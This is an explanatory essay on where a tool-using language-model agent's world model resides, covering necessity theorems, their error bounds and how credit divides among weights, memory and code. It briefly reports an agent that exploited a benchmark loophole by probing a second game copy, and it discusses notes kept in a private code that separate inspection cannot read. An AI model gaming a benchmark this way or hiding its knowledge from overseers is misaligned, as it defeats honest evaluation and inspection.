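# Where the world model sits in language-model agents with tools and memory

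## What a scaffolded agent is, and why it matters where its world model sits

A language-model agent is a system in which a large language model chooses actions, other software carries them out, and the results go back to the model so it can choose again. Programmers use such agents to write and repair code, and researchers test them on games and puzzles. The language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they do not change while the agent runs.

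On its own, the network only turns an input, usually text, into more text. The software around it, called the scaffold or harness, carries out actions such as opening a file or pressing a key. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a harness by what it does, which includes controlling what input the network receives, which tools it may call, where the agent's records go and when the run stops. By "the agent", people usually mean the whole system, made up of the network and the scaffold.

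*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent competent across enough multi-step goals must contain a predictive model of its environment. The theorem applies to the agent as a whole, so when the agent is a network joined to files, programs and control code, the predictive model could sit in any of them, or in several at once.

### One turn of the loop

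Suppose an agent is playing an invented game in the format of *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark of turn-based games with no stated rules or goal. Each game has a series of levels, played with a few keys on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. In this game, each key press moves a blue block one cell, and a grey wall stands between the block and the exit. Stepping on a yellow cell removes the wall, which returns five moves later. The agent knows none of this at the start, and it keeps a notes file.

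Suppose the agent is on the second level and its block is next to the yellow cell. The turn begins with the scaffold assembling the context, which is everything the network can read when it produces its next output. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this step for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold gathers general instructions, a description of each available tool, the permissions that apply and the current working directory, then adds the conversation so far. For the game agent, the conversation consists of the frames it has seen and the keys it has pressed. If the scaffold loads the notes file, that becomes part of the context too. The scaffold in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), for instance, writes memory from earlier sessions into the opening instructions.

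The network then produces some reasoning, followed by a request in a fixed format to press the right key. The request is only text. The scaffold detects the format, sends the key press to the game and receives a new frame, in which the wall is gone. It appends the request and the frame to the context and calls the network again. In Codex, each new context begins with an exact copy of the old one, so the context grows with every call. Codex's loop stops when the network's output contains no tool request.

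Saving a note works the same way. The network produces a request to write "yellow removes the grey wall" to a file, and ordinary code does the writing. Anthropic's *Memory tool* documents a notes directory for its Claude models, and the developer's own application handles all the storage. The instruction supplied with the tool warns that the context may be reset at any moment, and that progress not saved in the directory may be lost.

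That warning applies because, as *Phronix* (2026) puts it, a model keeps "nothing beyond what the caller puts back into a bounded prompt". Codex sends the whole history with every request. This includes the network's earlier hidden reasoning, which the scaffold receives in encrypted form and returns with the next call, an arrangement known as retained reasoning. In the grid game, no single frame shows how many moves remain before the wall returns, so the network can work out the number only if the context still holds the earlier frames, the earlier reasoning or a note.

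The context has a length limit, so past some threshold the scaffold performs compaction, which replaces the history with something shorter. Codex once used a written summary for this and now uses a shorter list of items, one of them encrypted and unreadable to the user. Compaction always discards something, and Anthropic's engineering post *Scaling Managed Agents* points out that it is hard to know in advance which parts later turns will need. If the summary keeps "yellow removes the wall" but drops "for five moves", the agent will eventually move its block into a wall it expects to be gone.

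### Where knowledge of the game can be held

Sander, Gidey and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols*, divide an agent's knowledge into knowledge encoded in the weights, knowledge in the current session's context, and knowledge from persistent outside sources. This is a reasonable first division, but it leaves out code. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) includes it, locating an agent's know-how implicitly in the weights and explicitly in the agent's program. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, find that a typical agent's world model is spread across prompts, weights, databases, tools and control code, which makes it hard to inspect and update.

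For the grid game, it helps to distinguish six places where the agent's world model could sit. A restart here means that the agent's process stops and a new one starts with an empty context, while the disk and the real game stay unchanged.

| Place | What it could hold | When it fills | After a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | General expectations: objects persist, walls block, switches open things | In training, before the game begins | Unchanged |
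| Context | Frames, key presses, retained reasoning | Call by call, during play | Gone, unless the scaffold kept a log and loads it again |
| Notes file | "Yellow removes the grey wall for five moves" | During play, whenever the network requests a write | Still on disk, but without effect until it enters the context |
| Program the agent wrote | A function from a game state and a key to the next state | During play, with revisions when its predictions fail | Still on disk and ready to run |
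| Scaffold author's code | Hints, an object detector, a search routine | Before play, by a person | Unchanged |
| Live copy of the game | The actual rules | When the game's developers wrote it | Rules intact; the position in play is lost if the copy stopped too |

The weights are trained before the agent plays the game, which limits what they can contain. *ARC-AGI-3* required every game to be new, so a network should start with general expectations about objects and walls but no knowledge of this particular yellow cell, though public games can leak into training data. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, removed the names of the game and the benchmark from everything his agent could access, partly to reduce the risk that it would draw on memorised information.

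Rodionov's system is also a real example of an agent that writes its own program. The workspace starts with nearly empty Python files for the game's dynamics, for reconstructing its state and for planning, and the agent fills them in as it plays. A checking program tests whether the code reproduces every frame recorded so far. Another helper runs a proposed series of moves in the code and in the real game side by side, and stops at the first frame that differs. The code the agent writes is an executable world model, and it survives interruptions. When the agent process crashed or froze, Rodionov's controller started a new one with a message that the previous session had been cut short, and the new process had to work out the state of play from the files.

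The scaffold author's code is easy to overlook because it is in place before the agent starts playing. In principle, that code can complete a game without a language model. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, released a scaffold that completes the public games by replaying the moves of human players. It makes no predictions, so it would be useless on a level with the wall in a different spot. The line between what the author supplied and what the agent learned can also blur, because some agents write part of their own scaffold during play. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes an agent that stores memories, writes reusable skills and revises its own prompt as the game goes on.

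A live copy of the game differs from the others because the agent can benefit from it without having learned anything. To find out what a key does, it presses the key in the copy and looks. Rodionov found that an early version of his set-up let the agent start a second game and try moves there without lowering its score. One old run appears to have done so, and he closed the loophole. Whether such a copy counts as part of the agent or part of its environment depends on where one draws the system boundary, which *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) treats as a design choice.

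### What counts as a world model

People use "world model" for at least two different things, and the difference matters a good deal here. In the sense that the theorem uses, a world model is predictive: it is information sufficient to predict, within a stated error, how the environment responds to actions. Richens and colleagues write $P_{ss'}(a)$ for the probability that the environment moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$. A world model is then any estimate $\hat{P}_{ss'}(a)$ that stays within some error $\varepsilon$ of the truth:

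$$\left|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \le \varepsilon$$

In the grid game, a state consists of the block's position, whether the wall is up, and how many moves remain before the wall returns. If the wall is down and the agent presses right, the block moves right with probability 1, so an estimate of 0.9 is off by 0.1. One-step predictions are enough when the next state depends only on the current state and the action, because they can be chained to forecast the result of any sequence of moves.

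*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) uses a different definition, in which a network has a world model if some simple function, typically a linear one, can read the current state of the world off the network's internal activity. For example, the network controlling a robot vacuum cleaner might encode the robot's place on a floor plan. A well-known case from earlier research is a network trained on the board game Othello, whose activity reveals which pieces lie where. The definition explicitly does not require the network to be able to simulate what actions would do. To exclude trivial cases, it does require that the same kind of simple function cannot recover the state directly from the raw input. The hidden count of moves would therefore be a better test than the blue block's position, which every frame displays.

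A system can meet either definition without meeting the other. A network could encode the block's position and the count perfectly and still carry no information about what the right key does. It would meet the definition of Li and colleagues but not the predictive one. Li and colleagues also mention a program that predicts every next position in tic-tac-toe from a stored table, and they think it unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game. It does have one by the predictive definition, which requires only that the information be present, in any form.

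The predictive sense of "world model", used from here on, does not require the model to be inside a neural network, so where an agent's model sits is an open question. A Python file can be a world model, and so can a page of notes if it is complete enough and something in the system can use it. If a world model had to be a pattern of activity inside a neural network, the file would not count, and a competent agent's model would be in the network by definition. Upreti and colleagues extend the term to the agent's knowledge of its own limits and of what its user wants. Those are worth tracking, but they are not predictions of how the environment responds to actions.

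### What a competent system reveals about its network

Suppose the agent keeps winning levels, heading for the exit only when it has enough moves left, and suppose that playing this well requires a predictive model. What would we have learned about the network?

A scaffolded agent's behavior shows less about its network than it seems to. Richens and colleagues treat an agent as a map from histories and goals to actions, and everything in a scaffolded agent's loop contributes to that map. The network may have inferred the game's rules and be able to predict the next frame from the history in its context alone. It may have written a correct program but be unable to predict much without running it. Or a search routine written by the scaffold's developer may do the predicting, while the network passes along its answers. The block could take the same path across the grid in all of these cases.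 The network's weights might also encode a great deal about how to learn games but nothing about this particular game.

Where the world model sits matters as soon as someone changes part of the agent. Suppose a developer tests the network inside a scaffold with a good search routine, sees it play well, and reports that the network can model unfamiliar environments. A second developer puts the same network into a bare scaffold that supplies only the frames and the moves so far. If the first system's predictions came from the network, the second system will probably play well too. If they came from the search routine, the report was wrong about the network, even though the developer's observations were correct. Developers routinely replace parts like this. Anthropic built its hosted agents so that the control loop, the event log and the workspace where code runs can each be swapped separately.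 Its engineers had earlier added context resets to a scaffold because one Claude model tended to end tasks too soon as its context filled, then found the resets useless with a later model. It also matters which part changes. In the hosted agents, a new control loop can continue from the old log, so whatever the agent had learned and logged is still available after the swap.

The agent's knowledge can also change when the scaffold stays the same. Say the agent is on level four, compaction has already dropped the early frames, and a clean-up script deletes the notes directory. Such deletions are ordinary, and the documentation for Anthropic's memory tool suggests clearing out files that have gone unread for a long time. If the five-move rule was only in the notes, the agent has to step on a yellow cell again and count. If the rule is also in a program the agent wrote, it can read it there.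 If the early frames had still been in the context, the deletion would have had no effect until the next compaction or restart. The weights are the same in all three cases, but in the first the agent no longer knows when the wall comes back. Similarly, an operator who wants an agent to forget something, such as a former client's records, can do so by deleting the notes only if no other part of the system holds a copy.

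## What the necessity theorems prove, and about which agent

Richens and colleagues prove their theorem by giving a procedure that estimates, within a stated error, how likely each action is to lead to each outcome from the choices of an agent competent across many multi-step goals. The procedure uses no other information about the agent.

Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem (1970) sounds similar but proves much less. Richens and colleagues point out that, under this theorem, a policy can count as a model of the environment even if it takes the same action in every state. Their own theorem rules that out but requires stronger conditions on the agent.

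### The conditions and the error bound

The environment must have a finite number of states and at least two actions. The next state must depend only on the current state and action, through probabilities that stay the same over time. The agent must see the whole state. Every state must be reachable from every other, so that the agent can recover from any mistake.

The grid game with the yellow cell fails two of these conditions. The agent cannot see how many moves remain before the wall returns, and it may have no way back to a level it has finished. A simpler game is enough for now. It has one room, no wall and no countdown, and pressing the right key moves the block one cell to the right with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves it where it is.

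A goal is a list of sub-goals that the agent must meet in order. Each sub-goal specifies acceptable states or actions and when one of them must occur: now, at the next step, or eventually. For example, "eventually reach the middle cell and press right, then be one cell further right at the next step, then eventually reach the exit" has three sub-goals, so its goal depth is 3. A goal can also include alternatives, and the agent succeeds if it completes any one of them.

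The competence condition compares the agent with the best possible player. Write $\pi$ for the agent's policy, $s_0$ for the state in which it starts and $\delta$ for its failure rate. For every goal of depth up to $n$, the agent must satisfy

$$P(\text{success} \mid \pi, s_0) \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'} P(\text{success} \mid \pi', s_0)$$

If the best possible player would succeed 80% of the time and $\delta$ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. A goal that even the best player would usually miss does not count against the agent. The original theorem also assumes that the agent is deterministic, meaning that the same history and goal always produce the same action.

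Given all this, the agent's policy determines an estimate $\hat{P}$ of every transition probability $P$, with an error of at most

$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For the unreliable key, $P$ is 0.7. If the agent is perfect ($\delta = 0$) at goals of depth 21, the error is at most about 0.145. At depth 101 with a failure rate of 0.1, the limit drops to about 0.068. Greater depth can make up for a much higher failure rate, so an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate at depth 901 has the same limit.

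The bound allows a competent agent to be ignorant of rare events. Suppose the key also had a 1% chance of sending the block back to the entrance. At depth 101 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error limit for that outcome is about 1.5 percentage points, more than the chance itself, so the agent might have no information that the outcome can happen. The limit is zero when an outcome is certain or impossible, as in a game with fixed rules.

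### How to read the model off the agent's choices

Suppose someone wants to recover the 0.7 by questioning the agent. The questioner picks a cell and a number of visits, say 10, where a visit means bringing the block to that cell and pressing right. The questioner then gives the agent a goal it can meet in two ways. It can press up first and succeed if the block moves on at most $k$ of the next 10 visits, or press down first and succeed if the block moves on more than $k$. No outcome satisfies both conditions, so the agent's first key press commits it to one of them.

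After that key, skill hardly matters. There is no time limit and every cell is reachable, so a good player can always get back for the next visit, and on each visit it has to press right. The number of successful moves then behaves like the number of heads in 10 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The agent's only real decision is which side to bet on, and the better side depends on $k$:

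| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ moves | Chance of more than $k$ | Better first key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Down |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Down |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Up |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Up |

The questioner asks about each $k$ in turn and records only the first key. A perfect agent switches from down to up at $k = 7$. Dividing 7 by the 10 visits gives an estimate of 0.7, which happens to be exactly right. The algorithm that Richens and colleagues publish first subtracts a half from the switch point, which would give 0.65. The switch establishes only a range, because a perfect agent switches at 7 whenever the true probability lies between about 0.65 and 0.74.

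An imperfect agent may switch in the wrong place, but its failure rate limits how far off it can be. In this example, any agent with a failure rate below about 0.38 still has to switch at 7, because betting on the wrong side at 6 or 7 would lower its chance of success by more than that rate allows. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 could switch at 6, 7 or 8.

The general bound comes from the same reasoning. With $m$ visits, the number of successes has mean $mP$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{mP(1-P)}$. Richens and colleagues show that the switch lies at most $1/\sqrt{1-\delta}$ standard deviations from the mean, and dividing this distance by $m$ bounds the error in the probability. A goal with $m$ visits has depth $n = 2m+1$ (one sub-goal for the first key and two for each visit), so substituting $m = (n-1)/2$ gives the formula above. For 10 visits, the mean is 7 and the standard deviation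 is about 1.45, which divided by 10 gives the 0.145 at depth 21. When $\delta$ is small and $n$ is large, a finer analysis shows that the error shrinks faster, roughly as $\delta/\sqrt{n} + 1/n$.

To recover the whole environment, the questioner repeats this for every combination of state, action and next state. That takes many questions, but far fewer than there are possible goals. The agent only needs to be competent at the goals the proof uses.

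### Agents that fall short of the conditions

Few real agents would meet a guarantee covering all these goals, so Richens and colleagues tested the procedure on agents that don't meet it. They generated a random environment with 20 states, 5 actions and at most five possible outcomes for each action in each state, and trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour. At every amount of training and every depth from 10 to 600, the agents failed completely at some goals that a better agent could have achieved. Their worst-case failure rate was therefore 1, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them.

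A simplified version of the procedure, with weaker guarantees, still recovered a fairly accurate model. The mean error was 0.171 for the least trained agents at depth 10 and 0.031 for the most trained agents at depth 200 or more. Deeper questions helped much less when the agent had little training. For agents trained on 500 steps, going from depth 10 to depth 600 reduced the error only from 0.171 to 0.155. The remaining error probably comes from the agent, since deeper questions cannot extract information that the agent does not have.

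These results support the procedure more than they support the claim that a model is necessary, because each agent already had an explicit model, which it learned from its training steps and used to plan. The procedure had no access to that model. The experiment does suggest that good average performance may be enough, at least in a small environment.

*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem that requires a weaker guarantee of the agent's performance. The agent may miss its performance target on some goals, as long as the probability of a miss is below one half. It also needs to be competent only with actions that work as intended in a given state, such as picking up a block with nothing on top of it, and the resulting model covers only those actions. The proof assumes that misses on different goals are independent,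 which seems hard to justify because an agent with a wrong estimate for one key would tend to fail on all the goals that involve that key.

The denominator of the error bound is zero at goal depth 1, so the formula does not settle whether an agent with only immediate goals needs a model. Richens and colleagues prove separately that it does not. Their second theorem covers an agent that is perfect at goals it must achieve with its next move and has no guarantee for longer ones. No procedure can use that agent's policy to put any limit on a transition probability. To choose well, the agent needs to know only which action is most likely to reach the target, and that is compatible with any probability. In the room with the unreliable key, an agent could know that right is the best key for reaching the next cell without knowing whether it works seven times in ten or once in a hundred. These theorems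 therefore give no grounds for inferring a world model from a test that scores each move separately.

An agent that is perfect at a single long-term task falls in between. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how much someone who knew nothing about the environment would learn about it from seeing such an agent's policy. If the agent is deterministic and chooses its actions using only the current state, this amount is the number of states times the logarithm of the number of actions. For 20 states and 5 actions that is about 46 bits, which is very little for an environment with 2,000 transition probabilities. So the near-complete model in the main theorem depends on competence across many goals.

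### Random choices and hidden states

Language models usually sample their outputs, so a scaffolded agent may not always answer the same question with the same key. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to such agents. The questioner now needs to know how likely each first key is, and looks for the value of $k$ at which the more likely key changes.

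The extension requires a failure rate below one half because, at $\delta = 1/2$, an agent can meet the condition with answers that contain no information about the key. It could do this by ignoring the question and tossing a coin to choose up or down. The chances of the two sides always add up to 1, so if the agent then plays well, it succeeds exactly half the time whatever $k$ is. That is at least half of what the best player could achieve, which satisfies the condition.

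The error bound is also looser. With $m$ visits and $L = \ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}$, it becomes

$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{m}\,L} \;+\; \frac{2L}{3m} \;+\; \frac{1}{m}$$

For $P = 0.7$, a failure rate of 0.1 and 50 visits (depth 101), this gives about 0.113, compared with 0.068 for a deterministic agent. For a perfect agent and 10 visits it gives 0.32, which is too loose to be of much use.

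A further result in the same paper uses simple goals instead of complicated ones, but it applies only to deterministic agents that see the whole state. The goal "at most 7 of 10" is complicated because it covers hundreds of different orders of success and failure, each a separate alternative. Cifuentes uses goals with two alternatives, a run of successes or a run of failures. With the unreliable key, a perfect agent would rather bet on three successes in a row (probability 0.34) than on one failure (0.30), but would rather bet on one failure than on four successes in a row (0.24). These two choices place the key's success probability between 0.68 and 0.72. In general, the error shrinks roughly as $\log n / n$.

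Cifuentes also drops the assumption that the agent sees the whole state, and the theorem still holds even when every state looks identical to the agent. The goals refer to the true states and have no time limit, so an agent that presses keys at random will eventually make all the required visits. Its only informed decision is which key to press first. To choose that key well, it needs the true probability, which it could not have learned by watching because it never sees anything change. The competence condition assumes that it has this information. If the goals instead refer to what the agent observes, an agent can perform perfectly without any information about the underlying probabilities. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false.

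*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) takes a more natural approach for a language-model agent that sees only frames or tool outputs. After a history of observations and actions, the agent bets on what it will observe if a given series of actions follows. The agent may choose at random, and it needs to do well only on average over histories and bets. A yes-or-no bet reveals which outcome is more likely but not by how much. To recover the probability, the questioner offers the agent a choice between the bet and a lottery with known odds, and varies the odds. With ten evenly spaced lotteries, the typical error is at most 0.05 if the agent always chooses perfectly.

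Nayebi also proves that such an agent needs memory, and the original grid game shows why. Two histories can end in the same frame, with the wall gone, when the block stepped on the yellow cell one move ago in the first and four moves ago in the second. After two more moves, the wall will be back in the second history but not in the first. An agent whose memory does not distinguish the two histories has to bet the same way in both, so if they are equally common it loses half of these bets.

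Memory here means any function of the history that the agent's choices depend on. It could be a list of past moves in the context, a counter in a notes file, or a variable in a program the agent wrote. The proof shows that the system must track the countdown somewhere, but not in which of these places.

### The agent is whatever produces the actions

All these proofs treat the agent as a policy and place no conditions on how it chooses its actions. Cifuentes describes the extraction as querying the agent "as a black box", and Harwood and colleagues state that they make no claim with their result about the form or implementation of a world model.

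Khetarpal and colleagues happen to use a scaffolded system in their experiments. A language model suggests moves for a simulated robot arm and predicts their results, and a search program uses those predictions to try out sequences of moves. The chosen actions depend on both parts, so a theorem about the resulting policy applies to the two parts combined.

This affects two claims Richens and colleagues make about their result. They write that a capable agent must have *learned* a model. The proof shows that the policy determines the model, but it doesn't depend on where the information came from. If a developer typed the rules of the game into the scaffold, the procedure would recover those rules just as well. They also conclude that a capable agent's model must be encoded in its activations, the internal activity of its network, because the policy is a function of them, but that follows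 only if the network is the entire agent.

The theorem applies to a fixed policy, but a running agent can change between questions. The questioner needs to compare answers for several values of $k$, so all the questions must go to the same agent. But the agent's context grows with every exchange, and an agent with a notes file may write to it after the first question. To keep the agent the same, the questioner can save a snapshot of everything that can change (the context, the notes, the agent's programs, any database it reads) and restore it before each question. If the agent relies on an outside service that changes by itself, such as web search, the questioner would also have to freeze that service.

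Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, include a similar requirement in their version of the theorem, which covers environments the agent can only partly observe. They assume that the environment can restart, so that the questioner can recreate a history and probe the agent again. An inexact recreation adds a small, bounded error. It would be risky to assume that the error would be as small for a snapshot of a scaffolded agent, because one missing line in a notes file could change every answer.

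### Whether a tool call is an action

The questioner must also decide what counts as the agent's first action, because the goals in the proof require that action to be up or down. Suppose the agent always opens its notes before it presses a key. If opening a file counts as an action, the agent fails every one of these goals, however well it plays. Its failure rate is then 1, and the theorem implies nothing about the agent.

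The natural fix is to treat opening the file as part of working out the answer, so that the agent's first action is the first key it presses. Everything it consults before then belongs to the agent, and the world model may be in the notes or in a program that the agent runs before it chooses. The world model may also be in a live copy of the game, if trying moves there counts as internal work.

One can instead define the agent as the network alone and treat the files as part of the environment. The goals then need rewording to require that the first key press, rather than the first action of any kind, be up or down. The conditions on the environment also become harder to meet, because a state now includes the contents of every file. If one file is a log that only gets longer, the system can never return to an earlier state, which violates the requirement that every state be reachable from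 every other.

Even where the conditions hold, drawing the line this way does not show that the world model is in the weights. The procedure records the agent's choices from a particular starting state, which now includes the notes. If the notes say "right works 70% of the time", a network that reads them and does the arithmetic will switch at 7, as any competent agent would. The questioner recovers 0.7, but the network needed only the ability to read and use the notes.

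### Agents that learn as they play

The competence condition applies from the starting state, before the agent has done anything. This is a problem for agents that learn a new game by playing it, as *ARC-AGI-3* requires. The goals in the proof require the agent to commit with its first key press, so it can't first use the unlimited time that "eventually" allows to explore. An agent that knows nothing about the right key can only guess which side to commit to. In a game with fixed rules, where one side may be impossible, a wrong guess means certain failure, and a single such goal is enough to make the failure rate 1.

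To apply the theorem to an agent like this, the questioner has to let it play for a while, take a snapshot and treat that moment as a new start. This requires the additional assumption that the agent is competent from that point on, across all the goals in the proof. The agent's record so far does not establish this, because it may have won four levels without having to find out what one of the keys does. The bets in Nayebi's version suit this situation better, because the questioner can pose them after any history. Even so, the agent must do well on average over some stated collection of histories and bets, and someone has to check that it does.

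If the agent passes, the theorem applies to the snapshot. The same network with an empty notes file and a fresh context might fail every question.

### Having a model and using it

Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows only that the policy encodes a model. It does not show that the agent plans with the model, and they make no claim about what the agent knows in any deeper sense. Suppose a developer works out the best first key for every question in the proof and stores the answers in a table. An agent that looks up its first key in the table and then follows a fixed routine for returning to the right cell would pass. The questioner could recover 0.7 from its answers, although no part of the agent predicts what a key will do.

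The model the questioner recovers is also limited to probabilities for what follows each action. Nayebi proves that these do not, in general, determine what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently. For example, if the block stayed put when the agent pressed right, the recovered model does not determine whether pressing up at that moment would have moved it.

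A poor result from the procedure also does not show that an agent lacks a model. As Richens and colleagues note, an agent can have good information about its environment and still plan badly, so that its choices do not reflect that information. They also describe a variant of the theorem for agents whose beliefs are wrong. If an agent acts competently by the standards of its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, with the same error bound, whether or not it matches the real environment. For a scaffolded agent, the recovered model could be an outdated file. If an update to the game made the right key work only 40% of the time and nobody corrected the notes, the agent might keep switching at 7.

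## How a system's model can be divided among its parts

When an agent switches from down to up at 7, some part of it contains the information that the right key works about 70% of the time. We can't tell which part from the switch alone, because agents built in very different ways can make identical choices. The three agents below are a thought experiment, and the argument based on them follows from the definitions and is not a published theorem.

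### Three agents with the same behaviour

All three play the one-room game with the unreliable key and answer the ten-visit questions. After the first key, they follow the same fixed routine for bringing the block back to the cell and pressing right, so they can differ only in how they choose the first key.

The file agent has a general-purpose planner, which a programmer wrote before choosing the room's probabilities, and a file listing the probability of each outcome for each key. The entry for the right key is 0.7. For each question, the planner calculates the chance of at most $k$ moves in ten visits and picks up if it is above one half. The agent's network only translates the question for the planner and passes the answer to the game. If someone changed the entry to 0.4, the agent would start picking up at $k = 4$.

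The network agent has no files or tools. When it chooses its first key, its context contains general instructions, the question and the opening frame, none of which indicates how well the key works. Because the network was trained on this room, its weights produce the right first key for every $k$.

The copy agent is a short program with access to a live copy of the room. For each question, it presses right 10,000 times in the copy, counts the moves, picks a side and discards the count. Its estimate is typically within half a percentage point of the true value. Any estimate between about 0.65 and 0.74 leads to a switch at 7, so this agent's choices practically never differ from those of the other two.

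The questioner's procedure returns the same estimate for all three agents, but the 0.7 is in a file in one, in the weights in another, and in the code of the live copy in the last. No procedure that uses only the agents' choices can tell them apart, regardless of the number of questions. The theorem is therefore consistent with the network containing all of the model or none of it.

Richens and colleagues contrast their theorem with a 1991 proposal by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued that the world is its own best model and that intelligent agents don't need one of their own. The copy agent follows this proposal almost literally. If the copy counts as part of the agent, the theorem still applies, and the agent has a model.

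Nayebi proves that two nearly perfect agents must draw the same distinctions between histories if neither draws unnecessary ones. The theorem doesn't determine where an agent stores those distinctions, because it holds only up to a reversible change of encoding, and moving a number from a file into the weights is one such change.

Real systems can differ in much the same way. In *How To Train Your World Model*, Ashok, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) kept one language model frozen as the decision-maker and varied the source of its predictions. The frozen model suggests five actions, a separate world model predicts what the agent would see after each, and the frozen model rates the predictions from 1 to 10. The system takes the action with the best rating. The predictions come from a fine-tuned copy of the language model, from a model that first looks up the five most similar recorded transitions,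 or from the real environment.

These systems behave differently because their predictions differ in quality. In a simulated online shop, a system built on Llama 3 8B earned 49% as much reward with the fine-tuned predictor as with the real environment, 24% with the lookup, and 4% with no predictions. The system used the same frozen weights to make its choices every time, so someone who saw only one of these versions could badly misjudge the network.

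### Counting the model in bits

Information theory can measure how much of the model each part carries. One bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The mutual information between two things, written $I(X;Y)$, is the average number of bits by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other.

To use this, one has to imagine that the environment could have been different. Say that a coin toss decides whether the right key works 70% or 30% of the time. Write $P$ for which of the two rooms the agent is in, $W$ for its weights and $M$ for its memory, meaning its files, logs and context. The room is then worth one bit, which divides as follows:

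$$I(P; W, M) = I(P; W) + I(P; M \mid W)$$

The first term on the right is the information that the weights alone provide about the room. The second is the information that the memory adds once the weights are known. The equation is the chain rule for mutual information, which Ay, Polani and Virgo (2019) state for any two sources and a target in *Information Decomposition Based on Cooperative Game Theory*.

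The necessity theorem fixes the left-hand side of the equation at one bit. For a perfect agent and ten visits, the recovered probability is within 0.145 of the truth, which is close enough to tell 0.7 from 0.3. The agent's choices therefore reveal the whole bit, and because they cannot contain more information about the room than the parts that produce them, those parts together must contain it too. The theorem does not fix the two terms on the right individually. They are 0 and 1 for the file agent, and 1 and 0 for the network agent. For the copy agent both are 0, and the equation needs a further term for the copy.

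A part carries bits about the environment only if it would differ had the environment been different. If the key had worked 30% of the time, the file would contain another number, but the planner's code would be the same, so the planner carries no bits about the key. Weights from a training run that ended before the coin toss would also be the same. As Zhou and colleagues point out, one set of weights has to serve millions of users with different histories. The weights are identical across those users' private codebases, so they carry no bits about which codebase the agent is working on, however much they contain about programming in general.

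The answer therefore depends on which environments are considered possible. If the key works 70% of the time in every room under consideration, there is no uncertainty about its success rate, so every part of every agent scores zero.

### The order of counting

The chain rule is valid whether the weights or the memory is counted first, but the order can change how much information each is credited with. Suppose an agent's training included the rule that yellow removes the grey wall, and its notes file also states the rule. If the rule was equally likely beforehand to be true or false, knowing which gives one bit of information. Whichever of the weights and the notes is counted first gets the whole bit, and the other gets none.

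A stranger case arises when the agent writes its notes in a private code. Let $P$ be 1 if yellow removes the wall and 0 if it doesn't. Accidents of training have left the network with one of two conventions, each equally likely and unrelated to the game. If $W = 0$, the network writes a tick for yes and a cross for no, and if $W = 1$, it does the reverse. With a tick as 1 and a cross as 0, the note is

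$$M = P \oplus W$$

where $\oplus$, or exclusive or, gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match.

Someone who finds a tick in the file can't tell whether yellow removes the wall, because a tick is equally likely either way. Someone who studies the weights can discover the convention, but the convention alone doesn't show what yellow does in this game. Each part alone carries 0 bits about $P$, but together they carry 1 bit. If we count the parts one at a time, we credit the whole bit to whichever part we count second.

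An investigator who inspected the notes and the weights separately would therefore find no model in either, even though the agent plays perfectly well. If a developer moves the notes to a new network with the opposite convention, the agent will be wrong about the wall. Notes in plain English don't have this problem, because many networks can read them. Real notes can fall between these two cases, as does the shorthand that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra writes.

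When a developer plans to change one part of the system, the planned change determines the order in which to count the parts. Deleting the notes while keeping the weights loses $I(P; M \mid W)$ bits, which is zero if the weights contain the same rule and one if the notes are in a private code. Replacing the network while keeping the notes could lose up to $I(P; W \mid M)$ bits.

### Conventions for sharing the credit

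The two cases are examples of what Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, call redundancy and synergy. Redundant information is available from either source, and synergistic information only from both together. Adding the information unique to each source gives

$$I(P; W, M) = \text{redundant} + \text{unique}_W + \text{unique}_M + \text{synergistic}$$

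The weights alone provide the redundant part plus their unique part, and the memory alone provides the redundant part plus its own unique part. That makes three equations for four unknowns, so one of the unknowns needs a separate definition.

Williams and Beer define the redundancy between two sources as the smaller of the amounts of information the sources provide about each possible outcome, averaged over outcomes. This measure depends on how much information each source provides, not on whether it is the same information, so it can count unrelated facts as redundant. If the weights contain one fact about a game and the notes contain an unrelated one, each worth one bit, the measure gives one bit of redundancy, one bit of synergy and no unique information from either source.

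Other researchers have proposed an identity property to rule this out. Under this property, if the target is a copy of the two sources, the redundancy must equal the information the sources share with each other, which here is zero. But Ay and colleagues explain that with three or more sources, no measure can have this property, satisfy Williams and Beer's axioms and avoid negative amounts all at once. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) establishes further conflicts between basic requirements, and *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) discusses an inconsistency that appears with three sources. A scaffolded agent can easily have more than three places that carry information about its environment, so any complete division among them will involve choosing a convention.

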